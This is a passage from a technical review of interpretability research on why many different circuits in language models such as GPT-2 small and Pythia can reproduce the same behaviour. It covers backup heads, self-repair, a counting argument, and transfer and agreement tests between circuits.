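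A low complement score isn't strong evidence that the model uses A either. The score is partly a product of the search, because the completeness term rewards finding edges whose removal reduces the model to chance performance. A search can also achieve this by including a few edges that the whole model depends on, whatever else is in the circuit. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt, found that complements scored uniformly low even when the circuits differed in quality.

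### Working circuits in untrained networks

A more basic worry is that the search may build a solution instead of finding one already in the model. Training a mask fits the choice of edges to the task, even though the model's weights never change. Specifying 1,000 of 32,491 edges takes about 6,400 bits, whereas specifying the right one of two names on 1,000 prompts takes only 1,000. The search therefore has a lot of freedom, though this doesn't prove that a suitable set of edges exists in any given network.

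Masks can produce working subnetworks even in untrained networks. The lottery ticket hypothesis originally held that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that would perform as well as the whole network if trained on their own. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a stronger result, since extended to transformers, that some subnetworks of an untrained network match the accuracy of a trained one without any training of their weights.

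In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built translation networks from a single layer of random weights by applying a different mask to the same weights for each layer of the network. The resulting subnetworks scored 29.45 on a standard translation benchmark by BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations. With word embeddings taken from a trained model, the score rose to 34.14, or 98% of what a small trained transformer achieved. The masks created a translation mechanism that the random weights did not already contain.

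These masks act on individual weights, which are far more numerous than the edges between whole components. So the result doesn't show that an edge mask could make an untrained GPT-2 small do IOI. Running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights would test this. *Break It Down* (2023), which used learned masks to look for subnetworks that handle parts of a task, included a similar control. It notes that success on a random model would show that a subnetwork's behaviour need not reflect anything the original model had learned.

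*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which the usual analysis detected responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It argues that researchers should, as standard practice, compare an explanation's score with the score the same method achieves on a randomised network, because a score can be far above guessing and still no better than the randomised network's. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison for IOI, so it is unclear how much of their circuits' accuracy comes from GPT-2 small's learned weights and how much from the choice of edges.

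This objection applies much less to the three-edge circuit. There are only 165 ways to choose three edges from 11, which leaves little room to construct a solution. The circuit's accuracy must come almost entirely from the weights and the earlier searches that narrowed the graph to those 11 edges.

### Alternative groups of neurons in newer models

Researchers also find non-unique circuits when they intervene on neurons instead of edges. The AI company Goodfire reported in 2026 that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how many neurons such a change needs and whether other neurons could produce it. Yavuz looks for similar groups in smaller models and doesn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

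The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each question, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", required two steps: identifying the main character (Simba), then his father's killer (Scar). Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons for each question and replaced their activations at the last token with those from a prompt that asked only for the main character. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

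| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons flipped the answer | Of these, questions with two non-overlapping groups that each flipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Here a flip means that the model gave the intermediate answer ("Simba") a higher logit than the final one ("Scar"). Twelve random neurons never caused a flip. The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest group that caused a flip had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough.

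Alternatives were much more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the logit difference between the final and intermediate answers before any intervention. Non-overlapping groups existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a difference below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger difference. The pattern is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results and the confident and unconfident cases involved different questions.

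Simple arithmetic might explain much of why confident answers had fewer alternatives. The neurons' effects roughly added up. If they added up exactly, two non-overlapping groups could both flip an answer only if the 12 neurons together had more than twice the effect needed for one flip. A larger initial difference makes that less likely, regardless of how the model organises its knowledge. Searching more neurons might reveal alternatives for the confident answers too.

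These groups of neurons also only have to change the answer with the rest of the model running, whereas Chen and colleagues' circuits have to produce the right answer with the rest of the model switched off. Activations taken from an unrelated two-step question also greatly reduced the model's preference for the right answer, so some of the change came from disruption.

A second experiment shows that a successful intervention can be misleading. On multiple-choice questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. For 8 of the 10 questions, the 12 neurons included non-overlapping groups that each produced at least half the full effect when zeroed. But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because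 those activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on this constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

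## Why would so many circuits fit the same behaviour?

The trained model may contain redundant parts, the tests may be too lenient, or there may be so many candidate circuits that some are bound to give the same answers. These explanations can all be partly right, but they make different predictions. If the model contains real duplicates, better tests won't eliminate them. If the tests are lenient, stricter ones should leave fewer circuits. If the number of candidates is enough to explain the result, untrained networks should show a similar variety of circuits.

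### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found redundancy in GPT-2 small while checking that they hadn't missed any name mover heads. When they ablated the three they had identified all at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun copying the right name to the output. They selected the eight with the most direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two mainly copied the repeated name.

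Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs, so that they could not respond to the ablation, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

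A component that acts only after another is ablated makes any ablation test hard to interpret. Suppose head A normally adds 3 to the logit difference, and head B adds 3 only when A is missing.

| What the researcher does | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ablate B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating one head at a time makes both look irrelevant. Testing each as a circuit makes both look sufficient, because ablating everything outside B also ablates A, which activates B. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but only A describes what the intact model does. (In the OR gate described earlier, both branches are active in the intact model.)

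Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish the two. They therefore rank heads by how much each head's effect grows when the name movers are removed. This ranking scored 0.941 at separating the known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model. The method needs a known set of components to remove first.

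Chen and colleagues reject backups as an explanation for why their circuits overlap so little, but their accuracy test sets about 97% of the model's edges to zero, which could also activate dormant backups.

### What causes self-repair?

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, which Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, though it might still contribute in GPT-2 small.

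Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it usually leaves a signal that stops the others. When that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text, and that they also began moving names on IOI when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The idea doesn't fit every head. Induction heads, for example, don't seem to be repaired.

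Rushing and Nanda also measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many later layers. It was usually partial, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution.

Some of this repair comes from layer normalisation rather than backup. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. By a rough estimate, this alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

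Cancellation can also look like self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The remaining 0.7 of the head's direct effect counts as self-repair, although nothing has replaced the head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such counterweights are the main explanation. They moved a component's signal gradually from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer, rather than simply ablating the component. A backup that switches on should do nothing at first and then respond, while a counterweight should respond in proportion throughout. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. Of the 81 downstream units they examined, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52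 of those were counterweights. They chose these 81 units for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may differ elsewhere. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

However, the IOI backups don't all behave alike. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that three of the four backups most like name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated. One head normally lowered the logit difference by 0.36 but raised it by 0.24 after the ablation.

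Heads that contribute all the time can provide real alternative routes in the intact model. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a larger example in Llama-2 7B, where several interchangeable pathways write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. Dormant heads provide alternatives that operate only when other components are missing. Counterweights allow a circuit to leave out groups of components whose effects cancel, but they don't provide a second route.

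*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) contains a tiny example of such cancellation. A network with one hidden unit per term computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

for x between 0 and 1. The first two terms cancel, leaving x. The third unit alone also gives x, and so does the first, because ReLU(x) equals x in this range. These two circuits share no hidden units, yet both match the network exactly. Removing any one unit from the full network changes its output, so a search that removes one at a time would keep all three.

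The two circuits are equivalent only over this range. If x = −1, the full network and the third unit give −1, but the first unit gives 0. Testing more widely would rule out the first unit, so even an exact match can depend on a narrow range of test inputs.

### How much error does an accuracy test allow?

The IOI accuracy score depends only on which of two names has the higher logit. If "Mary" is ahead by 3.56, GPT-2 small's average margin, a circuit's value for each logit can be off by any amount below half of that, or 1.78, and "Mary" will still be ahead.

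| | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Largest error | Difference | Counts as correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15.00 | 11.44 | – | 3.56 | Yes |
| Circuit 1 | 13.30 | 13.14 | 1.70 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Circuit 2 | 16.70 | 9.74 | 1.70 | 6.96 | Yes |
| Circuit 3 | 13.10 | 13.34 | 1.90 | −0.24 | No |

Circuit 1 makes "Mary" about 1.2 times as probable as "John" and circuit 2 makes it about 1,050 times as probable, but an accuracy test gives both circuits the same score.

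An error of less than half the margin in each logit is always safe. This limit is smaller on prompts where the model is less certain. With a margin of 0.1, for example, it is 0.05 per logit. A circuit can make much larger errors if they raise both logits equally or favor "Mary". The score also ignores every other word. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, so about half the probability goes to other tokens. A circuit can distribute probability among words other than the two names in any way without losing accuracy.

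If lenient scoring is a major cause, stricter scoring should make circuits more alike. The Edge Pruning experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this. IOI circuits overlapped much more when the search used KL divergence, a stricter objective than the task loss. The KL circuits were larger, but random circuits of either size would overlap by less than 0.01, so chance doesn't explain the increase. The least similar pair of KL circuits still shared only about half their edges, so the stricter objective removed much of the variety but not all of it.

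### A theorem about counting

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for their low-overlap circuits. The idea is that there are so many possible circuits, and so few distinguishable outputs, that different circuits must produce nearly the same output. Their proof has five steps:

1. **Linearise the effects.** Assume that each part of the model changes the output by a fixed amount on each prompt, whichever other parts are present. The proof counts each attention head and MLP block as one removable part, so GPT-2 small has 156.
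2. **Treat circuits as sums.** Choose D readout values, such as the logit difference on each of D prompts, and list each part's effect on all of them. A circuit's effect is the sum of its parts' lists.
3. **Apply the pigeonhole principle.** Divide the range of each readout value into b bins of width δ, which gives bᴰ combinations of bins. If there are more circuits than combinations, at least two circuits must share a combination. Their readout values then differ by at most δ.
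4. **Use the margin.** A circuit whose logits all stay within half the margin of the full model's gives the same answers.
5. **Select a low-overlap pair.** If enough circuits share one combination of bins, they can't all overlap heavily, so at least two must have few parts in common.

For circuits with s parts, the condition in step 3 is

C(156, s) > bᴰ

where C(156, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts from 156.

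### Agreement with the full model

Step 3 shows that two circuits agree with each other, but not that either agrees with the full model. For example, both might answer "John" on every prompt. Similarly, the pigeonhole principle guarantees that two people in any group of 367 share a birthday, but not that anyone in the group shares yours.

Step 4 of the proof requires each circuit to agree with the full model. The proof includes a derived bound on the difference between the two circuits, but a similar bound on each circuit's difference from the full model is given without a derivation. The missing bound follows from one of the theorem's assumptions, that the logits of every pruned version of the model are within δ of the full model's. But if δ is less than half the margin, this assumption means that every circuit gives the right answers, even an empty one, so the pigeonhole step is unnecessary.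 GPT-2 small doesn't satisfy the assumption, since removing the three-edge core takes its IOI accuracy below chance.

The pigeonhole principle guarantees that some combination of bins holds several circuits, but these may well be circuits that fail at the task. The most crowded combinations are probably those where typical circuits land, and most randomly chosen small circuits can't do the task.

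The linear formula also double-counts, because it adds the effects of the parts that the circuit keeps to the full model's logits, which already include them. A consistent version would start from the fully ablated model, or subtract the effects of the removed parts. The error doesn't affect the comparison between two circuits, because the starting point cancels out, but it does affect the comparison with the full model.

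Real effects also aren't additive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating all the other heads lowered it by 1.44. If these effects were additive, ablating all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68, less than for the 26 heads alone. Without the circuit, the remaining heads pushed the output toward the wrong name, so ablating them too raised the logit difference. The effects of backup heads aren't additive either, because their contributions depend on whether the name movers are present.

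### Are there enough circuits?

Even without these problems, the counting condition is hard to meet. Choosing 78 of the 156 parts gives the most circuits of any one size, about 5.8 × 10⁴⁵. With 100 bins per readout value, 22 values give 10⁴⁴ combinations and 23 give 10⁴⁶. So if each prompt provides one value, the theorem can't guarantee a collision with 23 or more prompts.

The proof's formula gives about 100 bins if each of 78 parts can change a value by up to 1 and δ is 1.6, so this division isn't unusually fine. The limit on readout values is lower for smaller circuits, because there are fewer of them. There are only 7.2 × 10¹² circuits with eight parts, so seven readout values are already too many. The margin assumption covers the logit of every token. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens, so applying the assumption in full gives far too many readout values on a single prompt.

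If the circuits must also overlap by at most 5%, again with 100 bins, no circuit size satisfies the condition even for a single readout value.

One reply is that the experiments select from 32,491 edges, not 156 parts. With 100 bins and circuits of 1,000 edges, the condition for a collision would hold for up to about 970 readout values, but the condition for an overlap of at most 5% would hold for only about 11. The linear assumption is also less plausible for edges, since an edge in the middle of a chain has no effect if another edge in the chain is missing.

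These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so low-overlap circuits may still exist even if the conditions fail and the theorem guarantees nothing. Similarly, a group of 23 people is too small to guarantee a shared birthday, but it is more likely than not to contain one. The theorem would then not explain why the circuits found by Chen and colleagues exist, but the evidence for those circuits would still hold because it comes from running them.

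A better version of the argument would have to show that several circuits come close to the full model's output. There are similar results for random networks. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) proves that a random network only a logarithmic factor wider than a chosen target network can contain a subnetwork close to that target. The proof relies on the fact that, given enough random numbers, some subset will add up to roughly any value chosen within a suitable range. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) extends this to subsets of a fixed size and to lists of numbers, which is closer to matching a model on many prompts at once.

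These results assume random numbers, and a trained model's effects are neither random nor additive.

### Separating the causes

Redundancy comes from the trained model, while lenient scoring comes from the method. The number of candidate circuits depends on both the model and the method, because larger models have more components and researchers choose how finely to divide them, for example by giving each token position its own nodes.

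Lenient scoring also amplifies the effect of having many candidate circuits, because the number of circuits that pass is the number of candidates multiplied by the share that pass. A huge number of candidates matters less if the test is strict. The main contrast is therefore between redundancy and these two causes combined.

| Change to the experiment | If the model is redundant | If many candidates face a lenient test |
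|---|---|---|
| Require the circuit to match every logit | Alternatives remain | Most alternatives disappear |
| Test on many more varied prompts | Alternatives remain | Most alternatives disappear |
| Search a copy with random weights | Few circuits work | Many circuits work |
| Remove two alternatives together from the intact model | Much more damage than the sum of the separate removals | No particular pattern |

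The evidence so far suggests a mixture of explanations. Using KL divergence made the Edge Pruning circuits more alike, as expected if the scoring had been lenient. But the 20 penalised IOI circuits together covered only about half as many edges as random sets would, so the trained weights restrict which circuits fit.

The control suggested earlier, which repeats the search on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, would be more decisive if it varied the number of prompts and used both lenient and strict scoring. The researcher would score every circuit on new prompts and use the trained model's answers as the target for both networks, because the random copy can't do IOI. If the random copy produced accurate, low-overlap circuits as often as the trained model did, the freedom to choose edges would be enough to explain them. If such circuits appeared only in the trained model and remained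 accurate under strict scoring, redundancy would be the better explanation.

This experiment would not distinguish active alternatives from dormant ones. To do that, the researcher could compare each component's output in the isolated circuit with its output in the intact model. A head that writes "Mary" to the output only when the rest of the network is missing is a backup, even if its circuit is accurate.

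## Do different circuits carry out the same computation?

Two circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation, for example when two heads are interchangeable and each circuit includes a different one. Two circuits that share a head can also carry out different computations, if the head carries different information in each.

Edge overlap compares only the structure of two circuits. To compare their function, researchers can test each circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it, check whether both answer the same prompts correctly, or swap internal values between two runs of the model. If one circuit fails on prompts that the other handles well, it must lack something the other has. But two circuits that both succeed may still compute the answer differently, since every correct algorithm for a task gives the same answers.

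### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model should then produce the target word. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text and made a set of prompts for each band. A typical word occurs about twice per million words in the lowest band and about 100 times in the highest. A fifth set, the control, mixed words from all four bands. They matched the bands for word length so that rare words weren't also longer.

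For each set they drew fresh words three times and ran ACDC on each draw. With five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other sets (points) | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96.4% |
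| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97.0% |

Circuits from the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. The gap was statistically reliable but at most 0.032. A researcher who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words from Pythia-1.4b would find an overlap of about 0.37 and might conclude that the model handles them differently. But two circuits for equally rare words would differ nearly as much. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, a difference in structure with no matching difference in function.

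The last three columns come from their transfer test. They started with the shared core (the edges common to the circuits for all five sets) and added the edges specific to one band. Write A(C, c) for circuit C's accuracy on prompts from set c, U for the core and S_b for the edges specific to band b. The gain on set c is

g(b, c) = A(U ∪ S_b, c) − A(U, c)

and the transfer efficiency is

TE(b) = average of g(b, c) over the other four sets / g(b, b)

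A value of 100% means that the added edges help with other words as much as with the words used to find them, while a value near zero would mean that they are specialised to those words. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the other sets, a ratio of 97%. The same number of random edges added at most 2.8 points in any model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues define S_b as the edges that only one set's circuit contains, but their figures don't fit that definition. In every model, the gain on the set's own prompts equals the whole circuit's accuracy minus the core's, to within rounding. In Pythia-1.4b, for example, the whole circuit averages 87.9% and the core 12.4%. They therefore seem to have added every edge outside the core, including those that two, three or four circuits share. Elsewhere they report that edges unique to one set add almost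 nothing to accuracy. The 81% to 97% is best read as a measure of how well whole circuits transfer.

### What the circuits have in common

The shared core retains 71% of the whole circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. Circuits in larger models may have more in common than this drop suggests, because a looser core, made of edges that appear in at least three of the five circuits, recovers at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models. These edges also vary less between bands. In Pythia-1.4b, their overlap is 0.66, compared with 0.37 for whole circuits.

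The shared edges include a mechanism known from other work on copying. Some heads attend to the previous word, and induction heads use this information to find what followed the same word earlier. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4b with the induction attention pattern belong to the strict core.

The unshared edges look marginal compared with the core edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges with EAP-IG and selected as many top-ranked edges as the ACDC circuit contained. Depending on the model, 59% to 84% of the edges unique to one set fell outside this selection, compared with 20% to 32% of core edges. Only about 1% of the edges unique to one set appeared in all three draws. This is good evidence that much of the structural variation comes from edges that ACDC could just as easily have removed.

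However, the circuits aren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rarer words. Rare words are harder for any circuit, but circuits from the rarer bands still averaged 82.9% on their own words, so the common-word circuits lacked something needed to handle rare words. They were also about 17% smaller, so they may have left out part of the same mechanism rather than used a different one.

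The transfer test also showed a small advantage for the home band, between 1.6 and 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation, because it vanished under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. Neither result strongly supports that explanation. Under zero ablation, the circuits in the three larger models hardly worked, so their accuracy was too low for much of an advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger than under resample ablation, at 5 to 7 points, but varied too much to reach significance.

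### Swapping activations between bands

In the interchange test, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the full model on one prompt and overwrote the residual stream at the final position with its value from a second prompt. In the four larger models, the output was then the second prompt's target word at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and average scores for same-band and cross-band swaps differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the model represents rare and common words in interchangeable ways.

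This result is weaker than it looks, because the reported scores come from the layer where the swap worked best. In Pythia-70m, 160m and 410m, that was the last layer. Only the conversion to logits follows, so the swap replaces everything that determines the answer, and the model must give the second prompt's answer whatever computation produced it. In Pythia-1b and 1.4b, two layers remained after the swap, so the test shows only that those two layers can use an almost finished answer from another band. Swaps after any of the first three layers never transferred the answer.

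A second version trained the swap to use as few directions in the residual stream as possible, and 12 to 32 were enough. It scored 100% in every model, even Pythia-70m, which answers only 30% to 67% of ordinary prompts correctly, so the training may have contributed to the score.

Another measurement did find a difference between bands. The logit lens converts the residual stream after each layer into a provisional prediction. In Pythia-1.4b, this prediction settled about seven layers later for the rarest words than for the most common ones. The delay appeared in all five models, and its cause is unknown. Rare and common words may go through the same steps at different depths, or rare words may need extra processing that a test of final answers can't detect.

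### A second task and a control with two known rules

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the structural and transfer tests on subject–verb agreement. Given "The curtains near the scaffold", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Across the three bands they could match for word length, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, and edges shared by at least three of the five circuits recovered almost all the accuracy. Rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger here, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common words to rare ones. The asymmetry in the copying task is therefore not a general effect of word frequency.

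High transfer means little unless the test can detect a real difference. To check that it can, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and recall the answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks.

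The same procedure separated the two rules in all six. Average overlap was 0.21 between circuits for different rules and 0.79 between circuits for the same rule. Transfer efficiency between rules was −6%, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, but the control doesn't show whether it would detect a subtler one, such as one between two copying methods that both use attention heads.

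### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

Mahale reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the IOI circuits found with the grid of search settings described earlier can't be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. On average, two of these circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, hardly more than chance would produce given their accuracy.

This conclusion depends on Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

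κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. For two circuits that are each 90% accurate, pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is 0 if they agree on 82% of prompts and 1 if they always agree. Mahale's average kappa was 0.015.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also calculated kappa, and theirs was low too.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
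|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a word | IOI |
| What changed between circuits | The words in the prompts | The search and evaluation settings |
| Search | ACDC | Gradient-based methods |
| Average circuit accuracy | 88–96% in the four larger models | 51–95%, depending on size |
| Agreement on single prompts | 78–93% in the four larger models | 60% |
| Kappa | Near 0 within a band, 0.15–0.27 between bands | 0.015 |

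The interpretations of the two sets of measurements conflict, though the measurements themselves don't, since they concern different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat agreement of 78% to 93% between circuits as a sign that the circuits do the same thing. But circuits with these accuracies would agree on about 79% to 93% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated, so the agreement adds almost no information beyond the accuracies.

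A low kappa isn't proof of different computations either. Two copies of one mechanism that each answer a random 5% of prompts wrong would agree on 90.5% of prompts and have a kappa of 0. Pruning could have a similar effect if each circuit keeps the main mechanism but loses a different set of minor edges. But two circuits with the same systematic weakness should fail on the same prompts, and a kappa near zero gives no sign of such overlap.

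Differences in prompts may also have lowered both figures. Same-band circuits in the copying study came from different draws, each with its own test prompts. In Mahale's grid, the random seed determines which prompts the procedure samples. If each circuit was scored on its own sample, many comparisons matched the two circuits' results on unrelated prompts. Kappa for those pairs would be near zero whatever the circuits computed. About four fifths of Mahale's pairs have different seeds, so a kappa of 0.015 over all pairs could correspond to about 0.07 for pairs with the same seed. Neither paper specifies how it matched the prompts.

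The low accuracy of many of Mahale's circuits can't fully explain the low agreement, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including the sizes with about 95% accuracy. A better comparison would run only accurate circuits on the same prompts and correlate their logit differences, which contain far more information than right-or-wrong scores.

### One task name, several mechanisms

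A model sometimes does the same task in different ways on different prompts, which the comparisons so far don't account for. Two circuits may then differ because they explain the model's behavior on different prompts. This is separate from non-uniqueness, in which several circuits explain its behavior on the same prompts equally well.

IOI may be such a case. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recount, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The circuits fell into families according to the prompt's sentence template, including the order of the names. A name mover head could also carry different signals in different templates while still copying the name. The families therefore differ in structure and internal signals,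 but they may not differ in what they can do, because Franco and colleagues did not test whether one family's circuit works on another family's prompts.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* provides that kind of test for several tasks, in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It first uses addition and entity binding to show that a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. In entity binding, the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must name what box D contains. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found a circuit for each task and one for an equal mixture of the two, each with 5% of the model's edges.

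| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who had only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

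To test transfer within tasks, the researchers then made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of words. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Of the 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither.

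The best evidence for two mechanisms is that each circuit fails on the other's prompts, but this was rare. When only one circuit fails, the result is harder to interpret because one circuit may contain the other. Some of these one-way losses were still large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that required retrieving the eighth.

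The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed both ways. An overlap of about 0.5 therefore hardly predicts whether two circuits are interchangeable, so the researcher has to run the transfer test to find out.

The paper proposes sorting prompts before searching for circuits. Its method scores every edge on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores and finds a circuit for each cluster. In all seven pairs that failed both ways, most prompts from the two variants ended up in different clusters. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also clearly specialised in different variants, while random groupings produced a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The method can find marked differences in mechanism, but a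 cluster isn't necessarily a separate mechanism.

### Shared machinery and task-specific parts

Two circuits might also transfer well because both contain parts that the model needs for almost any task. The coarse circuits that Li and Subramani found show how common such parts are. These circuits were hardly task-specific, even though the six tasks were as different as addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions.

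The circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily because they relied on the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma-2 models, they made up more than 90% of the circuits that EAP-IG found. The few attention heads common to all the tasks in Llama-3.2-3B had general-purpose roles.

By contrast, almost no neuron appeared in the neuron circuits for 85% or more of a task's prompts. The model may use different neurons for different prompts, or the attribution scores for single neurons may be noisy. Even if the neurons do differ, the model could still use the same algorithm each time, since different neurons in one MLP block may contribute to the same step.

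For Boolean logic, the same heads and MLP blocks recurred across prompts, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating random components of the same types. So even if two circuits share their components, those components may not carry out the task.

As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran their copying circuits on subject–verb agreement, where accuracy was at most 2.2% in three of the models, 7.1% in Pythia-410m and 17.3% in Pythia-70m. The agreement circuit scored zero on copying. General-purpose machinery alone therefore can't explain why copying circuits transferred so well between frequency bands, at least when the test keeps only the selected edges.

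### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges and colleagues asked whether a model keeps using the same algorithm when the components that carry it out change. They followed Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training on 300 billion tokens. At each of 154 checkpoints, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the model's performance. They also scored the attention heads in these circuits for known behaviours, such as induction or moving a name to the output.

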